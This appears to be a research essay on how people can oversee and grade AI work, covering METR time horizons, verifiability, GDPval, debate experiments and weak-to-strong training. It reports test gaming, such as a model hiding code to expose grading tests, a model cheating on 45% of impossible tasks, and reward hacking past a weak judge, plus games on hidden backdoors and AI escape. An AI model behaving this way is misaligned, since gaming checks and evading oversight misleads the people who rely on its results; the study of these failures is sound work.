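In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating made the model's time horizon even harder to measure, with estimates of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored these attempts.

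The largest figure is more than 20 times the smallest, and the choice between them depends partly on human judgement. METR flags suspicious attempts using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review those attempts and decide how to score them. Even with tasks designed for automatic scoring, people have to judge whether a passing score came from doing the task.

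METR can add longer tasks, as it did in November, but tasks that resemble real long projects are difficult to build. METR (2026) points out in a note on the limits of time horizons that its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

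Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark figures badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Using data from inside the companies, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A gap of up to ten times was expected, because experts who know a project work much faster than the outsiders whose work METR times.

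Naam's estimates may be closer to what an employer would see, while METR's tasks give a cleaner comparison between models. The gap suggests that people overseeing AI can't predict how well it will do on messy work from its results on checkable work of the same length.

### What makes a task verifiable

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei discusses tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as solving a sudoku puzzle. Other tasks are harder to check than to do, since checking every fact in an essay, for example, can take longer than writing it. Like Toner, Wei argues that AI learns most easily where checking is easy, which he calls the "verifier's law".

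*凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026) summarises the argument that five properties make a task easy to verify. The table applies these properties to two AI research tasks that METR has given AI models. The first is a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The second is to design an evaluation that METR's researchers would find useful.

| Property | Train a small model faster | Design a useful evaluation |
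|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: people agree on what a good answer is | Yes: the time taken to reach a set level of quality | Only partly, because it depends on what researchers need |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | Slower than that, because checking takes a training run | No: an expert has to read the design and perhaps try it |
| Scale: many answers can go through the check at once | Yes, with enough computer chips | No: every design needs an expert's attention |
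| Low noise: the result closely matches real quality | Mostly, though repeated runs vary a little | Less so, since experts may disagree and some flaws appear only in use |
| Continuous reward: the check can rank answers | Yes, by time saved | Only roughly, for example as above or below a bar |

Wei's properties concern training models, and they don't all matter equally to a human evaluator. Ranking answers by quality helps a model learn from small improvements, but a doctor deciding whether to approve a treatment may need only a yes or a no. The speed and scalability of checking mostly affect how much work people can review. Without an objective truth or a low-noise check, though, even an expert with plenty of time may be unable to tell good work from bad.

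How noisy a check is can depend on whose work it checks. Random errors tend to average out over many answers, but an AI system trained against the check can learn to exploit its errors. A set of tests may predict quality very well for code written by people trying to solve the problem, and much less well for code written by a model looking for the hidden tests. An evaluator therefore has to ask how accurate the check is on the work of the system being evaluated.

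People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. Wei's examples include writing an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a program. Scores given to philosophical arguments are easy to check once people have rated each argument, though these ratings, like any answer key, have to be right.

### What GDPval shows about grading professional work

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), tested AI on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as producing a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a care plan. A typical task took an expert about seven hours. The researchers published 220 of the tasks.

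Experts in each occupation compared an AI system's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. In September 2025, they judged the best model's work to be at least as good in just under half of the comparisons. The test is now too easy to be very informative about the strongest models. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, though outsiders can't check that result.

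The experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them about 66% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree on about half of the comparisons. If we assume that one piece of work in each pair really is better, and that experts make mistakes independently, we can estimate how often an expert picks the better one. Calling that share p:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

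This gives p = 0.82. On the same assumptions, the automatic grader picks the better piece about 75% of the time, so the five-point gap in agreement corresponds to about seven points in accuracy. Experts who shared a mistaken preference would agree just as often but be less accurate.

An average agreement of 71% also doesn't show which occupations or task lengths are hardest to grade. Agreement might be close to 90% on spreadsheets with definite totals and barely above chance on long strategy documents. Breaking the results down by both occupation and task length would be a good way to start looking for such differences.

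A newer test shows that subject area can be a poor guide to AI performance. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) describes GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026 to replace GDPval. GDPx gives agents up to eight hours for each task, in realistic settings that may contain thousands of files. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest overall, at 12%, and every model scored zero in law. In the MIT study of ordinary work tasks, people who worked in law had accepted about half of the answers from much older models.

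The two legal tests give opposite impressions of how well AI does legal work, partly because the MIT tasks were short and included all the necessary information. Scoring rules may also matter. On another legal benchmark, a single serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces a mostly good answer's score to zero on the main measure. The companies that wrote the GDPx tasks also sell training data to AI developers, which gives them an interest in showing what models still can't do.

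### Where the subject still matters

Subject area is still a useful guide to how well people can check AI work when the means of checking are specific to the subject. The proof assistant Lean can confirm a theorem but not a diagnosis, and a pharmacologist's training doesn't help much with evaluating a bridge design. Outcome records are also specific to a subject. A hospital with decades of patient records can test a prediction about survival, while a company planning its first merger has no similar history to draw on.

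Tasks of the same length and apparent difficulty can be easier to check in one subject than in another. Suppose an AI system writes a two-page argument that a new bridge is safe and another that a new law will reduce crime. Engineers can calculate the loads and test a model of the bridge. The people evaluating the law may have only a few earlier cases, which they interpret differently.

A field's subject area also affects which checks people build. Programmers wrote Bun's tests and mathematicians built Mathlib to help with their own work, and both later made it easier to judge AI output. A field whose members have never needed an agreed way to settle disputes may have nothing comparable when AI systems arrive. Making its tasks more verifiable could take years, even if each task is short.

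A subject area still seems too broad for a single judgment about whether oversight has failed. It allows a reasonable first guess about which tools, experts and records are available. But a hospital could be right to trust its doctors' checks on an AI system's drug doses and have little basis for trusting their checks on the system's twenty-year care plans.

### Separating the effects

Researchers could measure how much each factor matters by having people grade AI outputs of known quality and fitting a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant:

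log-odds of catching a bad output = subject effect + b × log₂(length) + c × verifiability

The coefficient b measures how the odds of catching a bad output change when a task takes twice as long, and c measures how they change as the task becomes easier to check. The researchers would fit a second equation for good outputs that graders wrongly reject, because a grader could catch every bad output by rejecting everything. They should also let the effect of length differ by subject, since METR found that length matters much more for AI performance on programming puzzles than on videos.

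A simple comparison of subjects could be badly misleading. Suppose graders catch 90% of bad outputs on checkable tasks and 50% on the rest, whatever the subject. If 80% of the mathematics tasks are checkable but only 20% of the medical ones, graders will catch 82% of the bad outputs in mathematics and 58% in medicine. Medicine would look much harder to grade, even though the whole difference comes from the mix of tasks. To avoid this, the researchers would need checkable and uncheckable tasks in every subject, with short and long tasks of each kind.

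Researchers would also have to rate verifiability before anyone graded the outputs. If they called a task unverifiable because graders did badly on it, the finding that unverifiable tasks are hard to grade would be circular. They could use Wei's properties to do this, by recording in advance whether an automatic check exists and how long a result takes to arrive.

The hardest part of the study is knowing which outputs are bad when the task is hard to verify. Researchers could plant errors, use old cases with the results hidden, or give a separate panel far more time, but all three methods over-represent mistakes that somebody can eventually recognise. The study would therefore probably overestimate how well people grade open-ended work.

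None of the studies discussed so far ran this regression. METR's comparison of benchmarks comes closest in method, but it relates length to whether AI systems succeed, not to whether people judge their work correctly. The study of doctors' disagreements on HealthBench did examine human judgements, and specialty and length left most of the variation unexplained. However, it covered only short conversations about medicine.

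If subject area had little effect after controlling for task length and verifiability, people could estimate which tasks they would soon be unable to grade, even in fields nobody had studied. If the effect stayed large, researchers would have to test graders separately in each field.

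## Do lessons from early domains carry over to later ones?

Testing graders separately in every field would be slow and expensive. People could skip much of that work if checking methods from Go, mathematics and software also worked in medicine, strategy and research, or if an AI grader trained in one field could grade work in another. Even if neither is possible, people may have learned from the early domains what AI failures look like.

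### What kept AI work usable

In the early domains, people kept using AI work after they could no longer judge all of it themselves. The table shows what made this possible in each case and which tasks in other domains have an equivalent.

| Early domain | What kept the work usable | Tasks with an equivalent | Tasks without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Rules that decide who won | Forecasts for next month, laboratory tests, drug trials | Policy advice when people disagree about the goal |
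| Mathematics | A program that checks every step of a proof | Parts of software and engineering that have an exact specification | Diagnoses, conceptual research |
| Software | Tests, and the option of going back to an earlier version | Advertising, customer service, policies a government can try in one town | Surgery, company mergers |

A drug trial is a little like the final score in Go, but it measures a drug's average effect, so it can't show whether an AI system chose the right treatment for one patient.

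A formal checker needs an exact definition of a correct result, which programmers can write for a routine that sorts a list but nobody can write for a wise merger.

Going back to an earlier version is probably the easiest of these safeguards to copy. A hospital could compare an AI system's advice with its doctors' decisions for a few months before acting on any of it. This works only if mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them.

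### One capability gap, four success rates

If oversight depended mainly on how much more capable the AI system is than its overseer, success rates in one domain would be a good guide to those in others. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one AI model oversees another that tries to defeat it.

They rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If G is the overseer's rating and H is its opponent's, then:

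chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is rated 400 points lower, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10), or 9.1%.

Each model also has a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues use a curve with two plateaus to link this rating to skill at a game. Below some general rating, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line. It levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows, which happens quickly in noughts and crosses.

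The 9.1% applies to a 400-point gap in skill at the game. A 400-point gap in general capability may produce a larger or smaller gap in that skill. If each general point adds half a point of skill for both sides, the overseer is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. If each adds two points, the overseer is 800 points behind and wins 1% of the time. One side may also have an advantage in the game when both models are equally capable in general.

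The published success rates also differ from the simple calculation because they assume that people can build a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose a general point is worth one point of skill and neither side has an advantage. Splitting the 400-point gap into two steps gives a 24% chance of success for each step and 5.8% for both, which is worse than 9.1% for a single step. If the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Engels and colleagues used the best number of steps for each game.

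| Game | What the overseer does | Effect of greater general capability | Success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters' ratings stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Works out which player in a group is lying | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for a fault hidden in a program | Opponents improved much faster | 10.0% |
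| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI system escaping in a simulation | Overseers improved, opponents hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. In Mafia and Wargames, overseers gained more from general capability than their opponents did, but their success rates are still low, presumably because they started well behind. In Backdoor Code, overseers started ahead, but more capable opponents produced more hidden faults that worked, although those faults were no harder to spot.

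The models date from early 2025 or before, and they attacked only because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the linear trends continue. The exact percentages are therefore poor forecasts for current systems. The differences between the games are more informative, because the same models were much easier to oversee in some than in others. A developer who measured oversight only in Debate would learn little about hidden faults in code.

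### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge picks a winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

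Most early debate experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that, with human debaters, judges did significantly better after debate than after consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training AI systems to win such debates also made them slightly more useful to judges.

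Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then tested debate on a wider range of questions, with AI models as judges, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When judges couldn't see the text that the questions were about, they did better with debate than without help, but judges who could read the whole text did better still. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where nothing was hidden from the judges, debate had little or no advantage over answering directly.

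In the experiments on stories, the judge can't read the text. This creates something like a capacity limit, and debaters help by quoting the relevant passages. Quotations don't help much when the limit is competence, as when a judge can see a whole mathematics problem and still can't solve it. The good results on stories are therefore weak evidence that debate would help a family doctor judge a specialist diagnosis. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions mostly negative results from an experiment closer to that situation, in which people with no coding experience judged debates about code.

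Later work has found some conditions under which debate helps even when the judge can see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems and grid puzzles, a second criticise or endorse the answer, and a weaker third decide whether it was right. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models they tested, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

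The critic helped only when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less themselves once a critic was present. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange. With only five pairings, the need for these two conditions is a plausible hypothesis, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that it holds for work that no program can check.

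Debate faces a harder test when the judge's verdicts also train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge and only source of reward. They used the answer key only to measure results. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and its accuracy fell even as its reward rose. When it also learned to criticise solutions, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed there for much longer.

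Performance peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the performance lost by using the weaker judge. In early trials the critic began writing at great length and won almost every time, whether it was right or wrong. Limiting it to 150 words solved this but ruled out longer explanations that might have helped the judge. AI systems also lost their lead over human debaters on political questions under a similar limit on length and speed.

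The newest evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In their experiments, 507 people chose between pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no clear difference. On related questions that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as transfer, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance. Weighted voting by groups of people did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

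AI judges were less consistent. In one version of the experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%. In an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate again helped people and consultancy didn't. But AI judges instructed to take on human personas were more accurate than people (78.5% versus 70.1%).

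Judges have done better when they heard an opponent as well as an adviser, rather than the adviser alone, in studies using stories, mathematics, code and contested facts. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because many of these studies made the adviser defend a wrong answer half the time. AI judges did better than people in some studies and worse in others, so an organisation would have to test both on its own work.

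### Breaking hard work into parts

Mathematicians can divide a proof into small steps, check each one, and be sure the whole proof is correct. Several oversight proposals would apply the same idea to other work by having people judge small questions and combine the answers into a verdict on something too hard to judge directly.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this would work for deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe. Some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgement, and the answers could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and every study misses the tendency if it is false. Then the chance that all ten miss it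 is at least 5%.

Machine-checked proofs also depend on shared assumptions, but Lean can list them. In strategy or safety research, people may not know which assumptions their pieces of evidence share.

### Training on what people can check

Developers could also train a model on work that people can grade and hope that it does well on work they can't. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers, some of them wrong, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) presented this as a way to go beyond human supervision, whereas scalable oversight tries to improve the supervision itself. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* means training a model on reliable answers to easy problems and no answers to hard ones, as *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) explains.

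Early experiments had partial success. In *Generalization Analogies* (2023), a grading model trained only on easy visual puzzles judged much harder ones with 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a program on one set of science questions to predict whether a strong model can answer correctly, and the program still worked to some degree on reading, common sense and mathematics. A grader like this might help sort a large pile of work, but people would need to know how far its accuracy had dropped in the new field before relying on it.

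Evidence on whether mathematics training helps with other work is mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that only some had carried their gains over to other tasks. These models differed in many ways, so Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, giving one copy mathematics problems and a program that checked the final answer, and another copy open-ended chat requests and a reward model that predicts human preferences.

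| Test | Before training | Mathematics with an answer checker | Chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Mathematics training improved the model's conversation, as scored by an AI judge, but by less than half as much as chat training did. Chat training improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had already learned something about sound reasoning from human preferences. If so, the result depends on the people who gave those preferences having been able to tell good answers from bad.

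Bowkis and colleagues would call ordinary writing an easy case, because people can judge it reliably even though they can't write down exact rules for it. They are more concerned about tasks where human judgement is poor. Suppose a developer trains an AI agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. To find out whether it has, somebody must recognise a better honesty test. If people could do that reliably, the developer could have trained the agent directly on their judgements.

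Rubrics, the checklists used in medical tests such as HealthBench, fall between an answer key and a general impression. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had AI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical scoring rule:

score = (weights of good points present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

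Suppose a rubric for answers about chest pain gives 5 points for advising the person to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and 2 for not telling the person to wait. An answer that misses only the question about other symptoms scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. If it also invents a clinical trial and no criterion covers invented evidence, it still scores 0.7.

A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which training on both answer checks and rubrics beat training on either alone. Rubrics can help even in mathematics, by penalising bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. They also allow training in subjects without an answer checker, but only to the extent that someone knows what a good answer should contain. Open-ended writing is harder to reduce to a list of criteria. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained without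 a reliable check tend to write fluent but poor text, and tries instead to learn a reward that identifies expert writing.

### Failures that spread, and failures people can recognise

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training began to misbehave in other ways. A badly written programming test could therefore do harm in fields that have no tests. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a strong model may also imitate a weaker supervisor's errors when they are easy to learn.

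Lessons about failures can also carry over. KataGo's record against professionals did not reveal its weakness, and the Go defences stopped known attacks better than new ones. A hospital could therefore pay a separate team to search for cases where its diagnostic system fails badly, and expect new weaknesses after it fixes the first ones.

Other fields could also copy the use of impossible tasks to detect cheating in programming. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The evaluators didn't need to understand the code in detail, because any passing score meant something was wrong. Evaluators could similarly ask a medical system to summarise a clinical trial that never took place, or a business system to explain a made-up sales figure. This catches invented answers without a specialist, but it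 can't show whether advice on a real patient is good. A model might also learn to recognise these tests.

### Practice for later, or a misleading sample

The hopeful view is that people should practise oversight while experts can still check the results. Bowman and colleagues took their experiment as a sign that researchers can make progress on oversight with existing models. Mathematics and code are good places to practise because researchers can hide the answers from the judge and use them afterwards to check its judgements. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues were able to see this way that their first model was fooling its judge. In a field without known answers, they would have seen only that the model's reward was rising.

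A sceptic could reply that AI overtook people first in these domains largely because answers there are easy to check. Methods that work on such tasks may depend on that ease of checking, even when researchers hide the answer key. A critic can show that a program is wrong by giving one input on which it fails, and a weak judge can confirm this in seconds. An objection to a twenty-year care plan is rarely so decisive, so the judge has to weigh it against other considerations, which takes the skill that the judge lacks.

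This seems right about success rates, which varied a lot across the four games even with the same models. Debate also helped more when a text was hidden than when the judge lacked skill. The argument is less convincing about warnings. People learned from Go and programming that AI systems can have hidden weaknesses and exploit bad tests, and they have no reason to think systems in other fields are free of these problems. If anything, such failures should last longer where nobody can check the answer.

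How far oversight methods carry over probably depends on whether a weaker judge can confirm a mistake from a short demonstration. This is possible for some mistakes in later domains, such as a drug dose that exceeds a stated limit or a strategy that counts the same revenue twice. Debate and AI critics could help people catch these mistakes even when the overall plan is too hard to grade.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising oversight on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and on finished research projects whose results came out after a model's training cutoff. Researchers could test whether lessons carry over by comparing several oversight methods on such tasks in programming, medicine and strategy. If the same methods did best in all three, practice in the early domains would be valuable even though the success rates differed. If the ranking changed from field to field,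 each field would have to find its own methods while it still had experts able to judge the results.
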